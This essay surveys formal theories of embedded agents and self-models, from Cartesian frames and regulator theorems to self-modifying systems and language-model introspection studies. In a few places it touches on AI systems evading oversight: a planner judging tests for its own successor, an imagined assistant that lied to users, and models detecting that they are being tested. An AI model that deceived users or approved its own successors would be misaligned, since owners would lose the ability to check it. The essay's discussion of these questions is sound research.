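*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents an agent by a table with a row for each option open to the agent and a column for each state of the environment. Each cell holds the possible world that results. Formally, a Cartesian frame is a set A of options, a set E of environment states, and a function from A × E to a set W of possible worlds. Decision theorists use similar tables to work out which option is best, but a Cartesian frame describes only what the agent could do.

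In an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), someone decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", is a set of possible worlds.

- The agent can ensure a property if some row has it in every cell.
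- The agent can prevent a property if some row lacks it in every cell.
- The agent can observe a property if, for any two options, she also has an option that gives the same result as the first wherever the property holds and the same result as the second wherever it doesn't.

The agent controls whatever she can both ensure and prevent, so here she controls whether she has an umbrella. She can ensure "I have an umbrella or it rains" by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent it, because it may rain even if she leaves the umbrella at home. She can't observe the rain, because the table has no row for carrying an umbrella only when it rains. If she looks out of the window first, the table gains that row and another for carrying an umbrella only when it's sunny, so she can observe the rain.

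Demski and Garrabrant raised the difficulty that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. These definitions avoid it. Nobody has to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says, since she may control both. But the definitions have some odd results. If the table had a third column, in which a meteor destroyed the Earth before the agent was born, she would control nothing, because no row would guarantee that she has an umbrella. She could still ensure "if there was no meteor, I have an umbrella". She would also count as observing the meteor if she could see the weather, because all her options have the same result when the meteor strikes.

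No agent can observe a property that its choice affects. Suppose that in some column, option a leads to a world with the property and option b to a world without it. An agent that could observe the property would have an option that gives b's result if the property holds and a's result if it doesn't. No such option can exist, because in that column the result would be b's world, which lacks the property, if the property held, and a's world, which has it, if it didn't. The same diagonal argument applies to program D, which does the opposite of what its predictor forecasts. It also means that an agent can't observe its own choice if the possible worlds record which option it takes. Levi argued from bets that a deliberating agent shouldn't predict its choice. The result about frames is narrower, because it concerns only what an agent can make its choice depend on.

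### Several frames for one world

Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and "chooses" between rain and sun. The mathematics treats both sides alike. Apart from such swaps and changes in the order of rows or columns, there are exactly three ways to arrange the four worlds in a two-by-two table. Here is the second:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
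| **Match the weather** | Umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |
| **Mismatch the weather** | No umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |

In this frame, the agent controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, but she can't ensure that she carries one. The third table has "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as its rows and "match" and "mismatch" as its columns.

The boundary can also divide an agent. Suppose the upgrade planner installs a change only if one module proposes it and another approves it. The planner as a whole controls whether it installs the change. In a frame where only the proposing module is the agent, the approving module is part of the environment, so the agent can prevent the installation but can't ensure it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a component a multiplicative subagent. An additive subagent is the same agent after it has committed to fewer options, like a planner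 that has ruled out any change to its approving module. They prove that every subagent, in their general sense, results from making such a commitment and then dividing the agent into components.

What an agent can observe also depends on how much detail the possible worlds include. Suppose a woman puts on red or yellow socks, looks out of the window, and then decides whether to take an umbrella. She can observe the rain if the worlds leave out her socks, but not if they record the colour, because she has no option of wearing red socks if it rains and yellow socks if it doesn't.

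Cartesian frames assume that the agent can choose freely among its options, so they can't show which physical systems have options. One can draw a table for a river as easily as for a robot. The theory is useful for comparing boundaries someone has already drawn, but it has no probabilities yet, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

### Evidence about where to draw the lines

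*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) shows how statistics can favour one table over another. Judea Pearl's methods can infer causes from correlations between variables, but someone has to choose the variables first. Garrabrant starts with only a set of possible worlds, and a variable is any question that sorts the worlds by its answer. A set of questions is a factorisation if every combination of answers fits exactly one world, and the questions are its factors. For example, rain or no rain and umbrella or no umbrella give four worlds. "Is it raining?" and "does she have an umbrella?" form one factorisation of them, and "is it raining?" and "does her umbrella match the weather?" form another.

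The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One question comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's. If two histories share no factors, the questions are statistically independent whenever the factors are. Garrabrant also proves the converse, that if two questions are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors, their histories share no factors.

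Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the woman makes the right choice about her umbrella on 90% of days, whatever the weather. Matching is then independent of rain. If this isn't a coincidence, their histories have no factor in common. Whether she has an umbrella and whether it matches the weather together determine whether it is raining, so the history of "rain" lies within the combined histories of "umbrella" and "match". Since it shares nothing with the history of "match", it lies entirely within the history of "umbrella". By the same reasoning, the history of "match" is also part of the history of "umbrella". So the rain comes before the umbrella, and the second table fits her better than the first. Whether she carries an umbrella follows from her tendency to match the weather.

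This still doesn't identify the agent. As Garrabrant notes, a set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame with no record of which factor is the agent. It does help explain why some counterfactuals are clearer than others. "What if it had rained?" changes one factor, but "What if she had carried an umbrella?" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the weather was different or that she made a mistake.

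Garrabrant also gives a stricter definition of observing an event. The agent's choice must not affect whether the event happens, and if the event doesn't happen, the choice must not affect anything the agent cares about. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails fails the second condition, because its policy of paying or refusing also determines what it gets after heads. By this definition, the agent hasn't observed tails, which fits the updateless advice to pay.

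Garrabrant describes these applications to agents as speculative, and the main theorem covers only finite sets of worlds. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach as an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs, one that can relate descriptions at different levels of detail.

### Is every good regulator a model?

Cartesian frames describe what an agent can do, but not its beliefs or models. In the title of a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". They concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

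Their regulator sees the state of a system and picks a response, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy. The theorem, as stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), is that the simplest of the best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which means roughly that it behaves like a coarser version of the system. It always responds to a given state in the same way, though several states may share a response. This is because if a regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, and the outcomes differed, it could make the outcome more predictable by always giving one of those responses. If the outcomes were the same, the second response would be unnecessary.

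Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than their title claims. It applies only to regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex", as John Baez and John Wentworth pointed out in blog posts and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) did later in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Other good regulators need not be models even in Conant and Ashby's sense. That sense is also very weak, since it includes a table that lists a response for each state, and even a device that always does the same thing, if one response suits every state. By the theorem's standard, which is predictability, a heater that reliably keeps a room at 50°C is as good as one that keeps it at 20°C. Researchers in artificial life have also built many devices that do their tasks with no apparent model.

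### Beliefs that depend on an interpretation

In 2021, Virgo and others proposed a different account of models, in which an interpretation map assigns a belief about the outside world to each internal state of a device. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the device from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what a reasoner with the old belief would conclude from that input.

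For example, a device that counts heads and tails can be interpreted as having beliefs about a coin's bias. Suppose it has counted three heads and no tails. If we interpret it as having started with every bias equally likely, it now gives the next toss a 4/5 chance of heads. If we interpret it as having started with more confidence that the coin is roughly fair, it gives a 5/7 chance. Both interpretations follow Bayes' rule at every step, so nothing in the device determines which belief it really has. But an interpretation is inconsistent if the device believes the coin's bias is fixed and yet considers heads less likely after seeing another head.

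The 2025 paper uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. Consider a thermostat that should keep a room between 19°C and 21°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose it starts in one of these combinations:

| Thermostat's state | Room temperature |
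|---|---|
| On | 19°C or 20°C |
| Off | 20°C or 21°C |

Every combination in the table leads to another one in the table, so the room always stays in the right range. We can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. Suppose the heater is on and the thermostat gets no signal to turn it off. A reasoner who thought the room was at 19°C or 20°C would know that it had warmed to 20°C or 21°C, and would conclude from the lack of a signal that it was at 20°C. The thermostat is still "on", which stands for the weaker belief "19°C or 20°C". Virgo and colleagues allow this because the device may lose information, as long as its belief never rules out something that could be true.

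Their theorem generalises the example. If every combination of device and environment states in a set counts as successful, and none leads outside the set, then one can consistently interpret each device state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. So any device that can regulate something has a model in this sense. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one doesn't assume that the device can detect the whole state of the environment.

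Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that, contrary to Conant and Ashby, there may be no need to build a model before designing a regulator. However, they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. Without one, we can't use the theorem to settle whether a particular system has more than a trivial model.

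### Whose self-model is it?

To apply the theorem, an observer has to choose which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to do it. Minsky also defined a model relative to an observer. Virgo and colleagues add that the observer's choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation fit are real features of the system.

The theorem implies that regulating itself isn't enough to give a system a self-model. If an animal keeps its own body temperature stable, the theorem gives it a model of its *environment*, because the interpretation map assigns beliefs about everything outside the agent.

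To call the laptop's battery estimate a self-model, the observer also needs two boundaries. If she treats the whole laptop as the agent, the battery's charge is part of the agent's own state, and the interpretation map assigns no beliefs about it. If she treats only the power-management program as the agent, the battery is part of the environment, and the estimate can be a belief about it. The boundary around the program separates the estimate from the battery, and the boundary around the laptop makes them parts of the same system.

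"Self-model" is therefore relative to two boundaries, but it still has meaning because, once the boundaries are fixed, anyone can check whether the estimate tracks the charge and whether the laptop uses it to control when the screen dims. Most disagreements about a particular machine would then be about either those facts or where to put the boundaries, so it helps to identify which of the two is in dispute.

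Virgo and colleagues suggest it may be possible to remove the observer. One could study every possible boundary and goal together, or score them and pick the best. One could also define a system's goal as continuing to exist, an idea inspired by theories of how living things maintain themselves. But by that definition a stone would be an excellent regulator, with the same kind of trivial model as the doorstop.

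### Could abstraction settle the boundaries?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most problems about embedded agents are really problems about abstraction. An abstract model discards most of the information about something but still reliably predicts some aspects of it. For example, you can predict a gas's pressure from a few summary statistics, and you can find the distance between two places on a street map that doesn't record potholes. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has to use models like these. Wentworth wants a theory of which questions an agent can answer with a small model, and how to translate questions between models.

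Such a theory might reduce the role of the observer. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves too, so "tree" is a useful category for people with many different purposes. If "agent" is similar, most observers would have good reason to draw roughly the same boundary around a robot and could justify it by how much it improves their predictions. Cartesian frames and interpretation maps don't provide this kind of justification.

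Wentworth adds some requirements for a model that an agent uses to make decisions. The model must represent causes, and the agent must be able to find its own computations in it. The model also can't treat the whole agent as a black box, since some of the agent's parts may have goals of their own.

A model that affects what it describes is a harder problem. If a traffic map sends every driver down the emptiest road, that road fills up. Wentworth suggests that the map could choose at random among several routes, and he expects a theory of ordinary maps to show how to judge maps like this. One reader doubted this, partly because a map that influences the world can produce self-fulfilling predictions, including very bad ones. The reader also suggested that uncertainty due to ignorance may be fundamentally different from uncertainty due to self-reference. The logical inductor's price of about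 0.6 for "my price today is below 0.6" is an example of the second kind. Wentworth presented his claim only as an intuition, and this objection is a good reason to doubt that self-reference can wait until the rest of the theory is finished.

### Is the upgraded planner still the same agent?

The planner's owners also need to know which changes it can undergo and still be the same agent. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that if a system can edit the tests by which it recognises itself, it stays the same only relative to a chosen frame. (A frame here is a choice of what to hold fixed, and has nothing to do with Garrabrant's tables.)

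Perrier represents three operations on a system's state as linear maps. U updates the system, D applies the tests the system uses to tell its own features apart, and R produces its self-description. U and D commute if their order makes no difference, so that UD − DU = 0. Suppose the planner recognises itself by its scores on a set of sample tasks, and an upgrade replaces the tasks. Testing and then upgrading may give a different result from upgrading and then testing, in which case U and D don't commute.

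The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. The self-description is built from the tests. It follows algebraically that UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. Unless these terms cancel or vanish, U and R don't commute either, so the planner's new description of itself isn't just an updated version of the old one.
2. For the planner to stay the same unconditionally, some non-trivial property would have to survive all three operations. In the algebra, this is a projection that commutes with U, D and R. Any such projection must also commute with UD − DU, and a typical one doesn't.
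3. Someone therefore has to choose which operations to treat as preserving the planner's identity. An engineer who looks only at behaviour may call the new version the same agent, while another who includes the tests may not.

Ordinary software avoids this problem because people outside it keep records of its versions. Perrier argues that a system able to rewrite everything relevant to its identity would have no such fixed standard. If there is a standard the system can't rewrite, its self-modification isn't complete.

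The best objection is that the third step doesn't follow from the second. Perrier concedes that the algebra doesn't rule out a property that survives all three operations. A typical projection doesn't survive them, but engineers don't choose updates at random. Suppose every upgrade changes the planner's tests and search methods but not its goal, and that testing and self-description don't affect the goal either. The property "has this goal" then survives all three operations, even though U and D don't commute. So by Perrier's definition, the planner has an unconditional identity.

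A planner might be able to rewrite its goal and never do so, because by its present goal that would be a bad idea. The work on trust in successors tries to prove that agents can behave this way. Perrier could argue that a goal the planner never changes must be outside its reach, but Perrier's theorem covers only updates that actually change the tests. It doesn't show that an agent able to change every standard will eventually do so.

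The objection shows that an unconditional identity is possible, but the owners still have to choose which property to preserve. If they choose the goal and the new version's model of the world uses different terms, checking that the goal's text is unchanged won't be enough. They would also need a way to translate the goal from the old model to the new one.

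## Does self-reference need a different kind of theory altogether?

Translating the planner's goal from one model of the world to another would mean fixing definitions and then proving that the translation has the right properties. The repairs to logic, probability and decision theory have the same form. Some researchers think that systems that refer to and change themselves need a different kind of theory. This claim is older than work on embedded agents, and its best-known version comes from biology.

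### Rosen's argument that life is not an algorithm

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, held that living systems model themselves. He described organisms as anticipatory, meaning they act on forecasts from an internal model. A laptop that dims its screen before the battery runs out does the same, so anticipation doesn't separate organisms from machines. Rosen's argument that they differ is about causes.

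When a cell turns sugar into other molecules, the sugar is the material cause and the enzymes that do the work are the efficient cause. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones, and something has to make whatever does that. In a factory, this chain soon leads to toolmakers outside the building. Rosen thought that in an organism it loops back, so that the organism produces every efficient cause it needs. He called this closure to efficient causation. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

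```
B = f(A)     metabolism f turns food A into products B
f = Φ(B)     repair Φ makes f out of B
Φ = β(f)     replication β makes Φ out of f
```

Something has to make β too. To avoid an endless series, Rosen set β equal to B, so the products of metabolism also do the replicating. He called systems with this structure (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair. He kept running into paradoxes or infinite regresses when he applied conventional mathematics to organisms, and he concluded that "life is not an algorithm", meaning that no Turing machine could model an organism.

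However, the equations do have computable solutions. Mossio, Longo and Stewart published one in 2009, using the lambda calculus, a notation in which a function can take itself as input. A much cruder solution is one line of Python:

```
def f(x): return f
```

This function returns itself whatever its input is. If B, Φ and β are all this function, then f(A), Φ(B) and β(f) all equal f, and the three equations hold.

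This program satisfies the equations, so they don't rule out computable models. But nobody would call it alive, so the equations don't pick out living things either. A defender of Rosen could object that food, enzymes and repair machinery are different things in a cell, while in this program one function fills all these roles. The objection is fair, but it adds a condition to the equations, and someone would then have to prove that no program can meet that condition. Better solutions than the one-line program also leave a lot unexplained. Abramsky and colleagues see a large gap between this mathematics and any plausible biological mechanism.

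In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) of the University of Sussex ask Rosen's question about minds. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every general model of computation so far has turned out to compute the same functions. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that cognitive science has tacitly treated the thesis as a limit on minds as well as on calculation. They think that life and cognition may not be entirely bound by this limit, and that researchers should examine non-algorithmic possibilities.

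Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish between a system that a computer can model and a system that is itself computing. Their example is the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. We can describe it with an algorithm, but most people would say that it simply follows its own physics, and an algorithmic replacement would perform much worse. This distinction doesn't support Rosen's stronger claim that a Turing machine couldn't even *model* an organism. They also point out that undecidability proofs in physics all rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision. Such proofs show that certain models are undecidable, but not that anything in nature is, so they can't establish that a brain does something no computer could simulate.

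### Systems that change their own rules

Abramsky and colleagues make a claim that doesn't depend on exceeding Turing machines. Their group includes computer scientists and the biologist Michael Levin, and their paper came out of a workshop in 2023. They think the usual formalisms struggle with systems that change the rules they run by. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changes | Their name for it | Example in the upgrade planner |
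|---|---|---|
| The state of a system | Variation | It stores a new test result |
| The model that describes how the system behaves | Innovation | It adopts new search code |
| The language in which the model is written | Transformation | It adopts a new language for writing code |

Calculus handles variation well, but it has no procedure for detecting that a set of differential equations is missing an equation, or for adding one halfway through the solution. Most programming languages are designed to prevent a program from changing its own code while it runs.

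These limits come from how people usually write models, not from what a fixed set of rules can describe. A Turing machine can store a program on its tape and rewrite it, and in 1982 3-LISP gave programs access to their own execution. Abramsky and colleagues accept that Python can generate new code as it runs, but they want a method for building open-ended systems this way and a theory for analysing the results. They explain why this is hard by comparing two professions. Software engineers avoid self-modifying code because they can't control it or predict what it will do, while researchers in artificial life want it for the same reasons. Like the engineers, the planner's owners need a system they can control and predict.

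The closest existing tools are programs that evolve. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, combines parts of them, and keeps those that do best on some task. The rules for making changes are usually fixed, but they can be programs too. A system called EvoMachina has a Mutator that alters other programs and a MutatorMutator that alters Mutators, including itself. Another system, Stringmol, has produced both innovation and transformation. These results about self-modifying programs come from watching simulations, and they don't guarantee what a program will become. Abramsky and colleagues doubt that EvoMachina could ever invent a way to combine two programs, because its underlying fixed rules aren't rich enough.

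Changing the number of agents is harder still. If someone cuts off the front few millimetres of a slime mould that is growing towards food, the piece can eat alone or rejoin the rest. If it rejoins, there is no longer a separate individual to receive a payoff. Ordinary game theory starts with a list of players, so it can't represent a choice that determines who the players are. Some of the group are adding "merge" and "split" to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but as far as they know, the mathematics for this doesn't exist yet. A program that can copy itself, or merge with its copies, would raise the same problem.

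### How time turns a paradox into a process

Take the sentence "this sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. The philosopher Patrick Grim treats these two steps as events in time. If x is the sentence's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the contradiction x = 1 − x becomes a rule for getting the next value from the current one:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − xₙ

Starting from 1, the values are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is not paradoxical. Abramsky and colleagues think that paradoxes of self-reference arise in general from leaving out time. They argue that a system that refers to itself is performing an operation, and that the system has changed by the time the operation ends.

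Their argument works best for processes such as growth, where cells rebuild the tissue they belong to. It doesn't fit every kind of self-reference. "This sentence has five words" is true without any process, and a quine can print its own text without altering it. Adding time also changes the question, because Grim's rule describes a sentence that says it was false a moment ago. The original sentence still has no consistent truth value.

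Suppose program D's predictor issues a forecast every morning and D does the opposite every afternoon. The time gap removes the paradox, but every forecast is still wrong.

The biologist Francisco Varela and the mathematician Louis Kauffman built this kind of oscillation into logic. They started from George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969), which presents a calculus with one symbol, a mark that separates an inside from an outside. Two marks side by side equal one mark, and a mark around another mark equals nothing. If the mark stands for "true" and drawing a mark around an expression stands for "not", the result is ordinary true-or-false logic. Spencer-Brown then allowed an expression to appear inside itself, which gives equations like J = ¬J.

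In 1975, Varela added a third value for such expressions. He and Kauffman later used waveforms, which are endless alternating sequences. Negating a waveform means swapping its 0s and 1s and then shifting it by one step. Swapping turns 1010… into 0101…, and shifting turns it back into 1010…, so this waveform is its own negation and solves J = ¬J. However, the familiar law that "P or not P" is always true no longer holds, because "J or not J" is just J, which is not always true.

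Varela also helped develop the theory of autopoiesis, which describes a cell as a network of processes that keeps producing itself, and the calculus let him write such loops down. But the calculus doesn't cover how a system should form beliefs or choose actions, so it doesn't help Emmy decide what to do.

### Streams, and sets that contain themselves

Algebra builds new objects out of old ones. For example, one can reach every whole number by starting at zero and repeatedly adding 1. Coalgebra describes an object by how it comes apart. A stream is an endless sequence, and one can always take off its first item and be left with another stream. Abramsky and colleagues give this definition:

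S = ⟨a, b, S⟩

It means "a, then b, then S again", which unfolds to a, b, a, b and so on forever. The definition is circular, but it works because each pass produces two items before returning to S. Every stream satisfies S = S, so that equation doesn't define a particular stream. A stream whose first item is the opposite of its own first item can't exist, but a similar definition works if it includes a delay. A stream that starts with 0 and continues with a copy of itself with every 0 and 1 swapped is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same alternation as Grim's blinking light.

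Coalgebra also provides a method of proof for things that never end. Let T = ⟨a, b, a, b, T⟩. To show that S and T are the same stream, go through them side by side:

| Step | Rest of S | Rest of T | First items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, S | a, b, a, b, T | a and a |
| 2 | b, S | b, a, b, T | b and b |
| 3 | S | a, b, T | a and a |
| 4 | b, S | b, T | b and b |

After step 4, S and T are both back where they started, so four comparisons are enough to prove that S and T match on all of their infinitely many items. The planner could use this method, called coinduction, to prove that two versions of a small component will always respond alike. The list of pairs would be far too long for the whole planner, and the method isn't much use for an upgrade that is supposed to behave differently.

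Sets can be circular in the same way. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Standard set theory avoids this contradiction by allowing a property to pick out members only from an existing set. A separate rule, the axiom of foundation, requires every set to be built from sets formed before it, which excludes a set x whose only member is itself, written x = {x}.

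The British logician Peter Aczel showed in 1988 that the second restriction is optional. A set can be drawn as a dot with arrows to dots for its members. Aczel's axiom is that the dots in any such drawing can be matched to sets in exactly one way. A single dot with an arrow to itself depicts x = {x}. Two dots with arrows to each other depict y = {z} and z = {y}. Matching both dots to x also works, so y and z must both be x. Aczel proved that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent with his axiom in place of foundation. Russell's set doesn't return, because Aczel's theory keeps the first restriction. One can still collect the members of a given set that don't contain themselves, but Russell's argument then shows only that this collection isn't a member of the given set.

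Such sets give an exact meaning to some descriptions that seem to go on forever. For example, a set that contains itself can represent the sentence game theorists use to define common knowledge as one object. Minsky was puzzled that a man's world-model contains his model of that world-model. Aczel's sets show that this mutual containment is consistent and that a small drawing with a loop can describe it completely. These sets don't remove the limit that finite memory puts on self-models.

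### Definitions by successive approximation

The lambda calculus needs functions that can apply to themselves, which the diagonal argument seems to rule out. In 1969, the logician Dana Scott showed how to allow them by restricting which functions count, as Higuchi's sets of rules do, and his approach became domain theory.

Domain theory also explains what a self-referential definition means. The factorial of a number n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and programmers often define it in terms of itself:

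F(n) = 1 if n is 0, and n × F(n − 1) otherwise

Start with a function that is undefined everywhere, put it in place of F on the right-hand side, and read off a slightly better function on the left. Then repeat:

| Round | F(0) | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
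| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | undefined |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Each round adds an answer without changing earlier ones. The definition describes the function that is the limit of these rounds. This function is a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged.

The same procedure gives every such definition a meaning, though that meaning may just be "undefined". For the definition G(n) = G(n) + 1, G stays undefined after every round, which is correct because a program written this way would run forever. The liar sentence also stays undefined. In Rosen's equations, f, Φ and B all stay undefined if they start that way, so the loop can't generate an organism unless the chemistry is added separately.

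All this depends on allowing "undefined" as a value, and on the restriction, which Higuchi's sets of rules obey, that more input never removes any output. No function can therefore have the rule "answer 1 if the other program never answers". Excluding this rule changes nothing in computation, where Turing's halting theorem already rules it out, but it causes difficulties in the theory of choice.

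Spyros Vassilakis, an economist, came closest to turning domain theory into a theory of agents. He studied games in which the players can change the rules, including the rules for changing the rules. From one game, he constructed a universal game that already contains every game the players could reach by such changes, much as Scott's space contains its own functions. He wanted to find the equilibria of these games, where no player gains by acting differently. Abramsky and colleagues admire this work but report that it ran into unresolved obstacles. Domain theory's versions of collections of sets and of probability distributions lack some key properties of the ordinary ones, so the usual ideas of a solution to a game don't fully carry over.

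Coalgebra is closer to ordinary set theory and avoids some of these difficulties, but it can't represent full self-application. Abramsky and colleagues are also unsure how useful it will be for systems whose structure evolves. Both theories have theorems about programs that refer to themselves, but they lack an account of what such a program should believe or choose.

### Live theory

Scott and Aczel changed which objects mathematics allows, but they still defined those objects exactly and proved theorems about them. Sahil, an AI safety researcher who publishes under one name, questions whether a theory should consist of fixed definitions at all. He developed his proposal, "live theory", partly in the company of Abram Demski, but says almost none of the content is Demski's.

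A conventional theory is general because it has variables. A physicist writes a formula once, and an engineer substitutes the mass and speed of a particular car. Sahil proposes theories that adapt in more ways than variables and parameters allow. A researcher would write an informal "theory-prompt", which explains an idea with examples and intuitions. To apply it to a particular case, an AI system would read the prompt with a description of the case and write a formal definition for that case. The definitions for different cases need not share a formula.

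Researchers sometimes do this by hand already. Economists, for example, have built several models of the idea that inflation comes from conflict over relative prices, and these models aren't versions of one equation. *scaling what used not to scale*, an introduction to live theory, gives the example of mathematicians, who often think in pictures and hunches and translate them into proofs only when they need to. They publish the proofs, but the hunches mostly pass from supervisor to student. The hope is that easy AI translation would let people share the hunches as widely as the proofs.

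The proposal depends on a forecast that AI will become fast and cheap enough to use everywhere while people still supply the main ideas. Sahil compares those who overlook this possibility to people in the telegraph era who could imagine sending more messages but not schooling by video call. Part of the forecast looks reasonable, since AI agents already wrote most of the formal proofs for Duclaux and colleagues. But if AI systems start to supply the main ideas too, the period that live theory is designed for could be short.

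For the upgrade planner, the theory-prompt might explain what the owners mean by "the same goal", with examples of changes they would and wouldn't accept. Each time the planner proposed a new version, an AI system would turn the prompt into a test for that version. This approach is attractive because the owners don't have a single definition that would still fit when the planner's model of the world changes.

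But the owners would have to trust the system that writes the test. Readers of Duclaux and colleagues' proofs had only a few definitions to check. Live theory leaves the definitions to an AI system as well, and no proof checker can tell whether a definition captures what someone meant. If the planner, or something like it, writes the test, the owners are again relying on the planner's judgement to approve its successor. People could review each test, but the more tests they had to review, the less work they would save by not having a fixed definition.

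Readers have also complained that the central terms are vague, above all "sensitivity", which live theory is supposed to increase. One answer was that a system is sensitive to something if it responds with care because that thing is meaningful, but this replaces one unclear word with several. A more consistent reply is that "sensitivity" may have no single formal definition, and that people could still use it through a theory-prompt. That may be true, but "effective procedure" was also an informal term until Turing defined it. The first attempts to define "agent" or "deception" disagree, but that doesn't show that a single definition of either is impossible.

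Another objection is that the link to risk from AI is unclear. A dangerous AI system might be extremely sensitive to context and use what it notices for its own ends. It might also understand exactly what people mean by "good" and do the opposite. The reply was that an AI system moved only by its own goals is insensitive to everyone else's. On that definition the objection no longer applies, but the hard part is now making an AI system sensitive to others' goals, and live theory has no method for that yet. *scaling what used not to scale* gives only an imagined example. In it, a developer whose AI assistant has lied to users combines philosophy, machine learning and the biology of mimicry into an "update prompt", which adapts to each user's situation and keeps steering the assistant.

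Sahil also has an argument about risk. He thinks that connecting a capable model to a program that makes it act won't easily produce an agent that looks after itself, and that people could shut it down because of gaps in what it attends to. In one version of the argument, the gap is in the agent's self-model. If someone copied a person's mind into a simulated bedroom, her sense of cold would track the simulated air, while her survival would depend on the temperature of a processor she can't feel. A self-model can be about the wrong thing in this way. But someone could tell her about the processor and give her a reading from it, and a laptop already monitors its own temperature with a cheap sensor. The argument gives little reason to expect such a mistake to last in a system that can learn.

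Live theory so far has no theorem or experiment about agents. *scaling what used not to scale* says that live theory "barely" exists, and many of its developers' projects are prototypes of software interfaces. In a modest first test, several people could apply the same theory-prompt for "deception" to cases on which experts already agree, and see whether the definitions the AI system writes give the experts' answers more often than one fixed definition does.

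## Do present AI systems model themselves?

People already use AI systems that write code and describe themselves fluently. Most of these are language models, networks trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. If a language model writes that it would never give in to pressure, it may have learned to write this because that text contains many descriptions by people and AI systems of themselves. Researchers therefore look for tests that a model can pass only if its answers depend on facts about that particular model.

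Four abilities are easy to confuse here:

- predicting its own behaviour, such as the next word it would write;
- describing its own dispositions, such as how often it takes risks;
- detecting its own internal states, such as a change that someone has made to them;
- knowing its situation, such as whether someone is testing it.

Many of the tests look for privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. A self-model doesn't require privileged access, since an engineer can read a laptop's battery estimate as easily as the laptop can. But privileged access would be good evidence that a model isn't just repeating text about AI from its training data.

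### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. They fine-tuned a model, that is, trained it further on a smaller set of 30,000 examples, with questions such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Both had to predict the first model's behavior on new kinds of prompts, without writing out any reasoning.

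| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama itself did, even though GPT-4o was more capable, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a third model, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

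Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second character of its response by working out the response internally and reading off that character. This would explain why the models failed with longer responses, since simulating a program takes about as much computation as running it. For example, they couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

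Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out a weakness in this comparison. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so Llama might learn Llama's behavior more easily than GPT-4o does, even without access to its own internal states.

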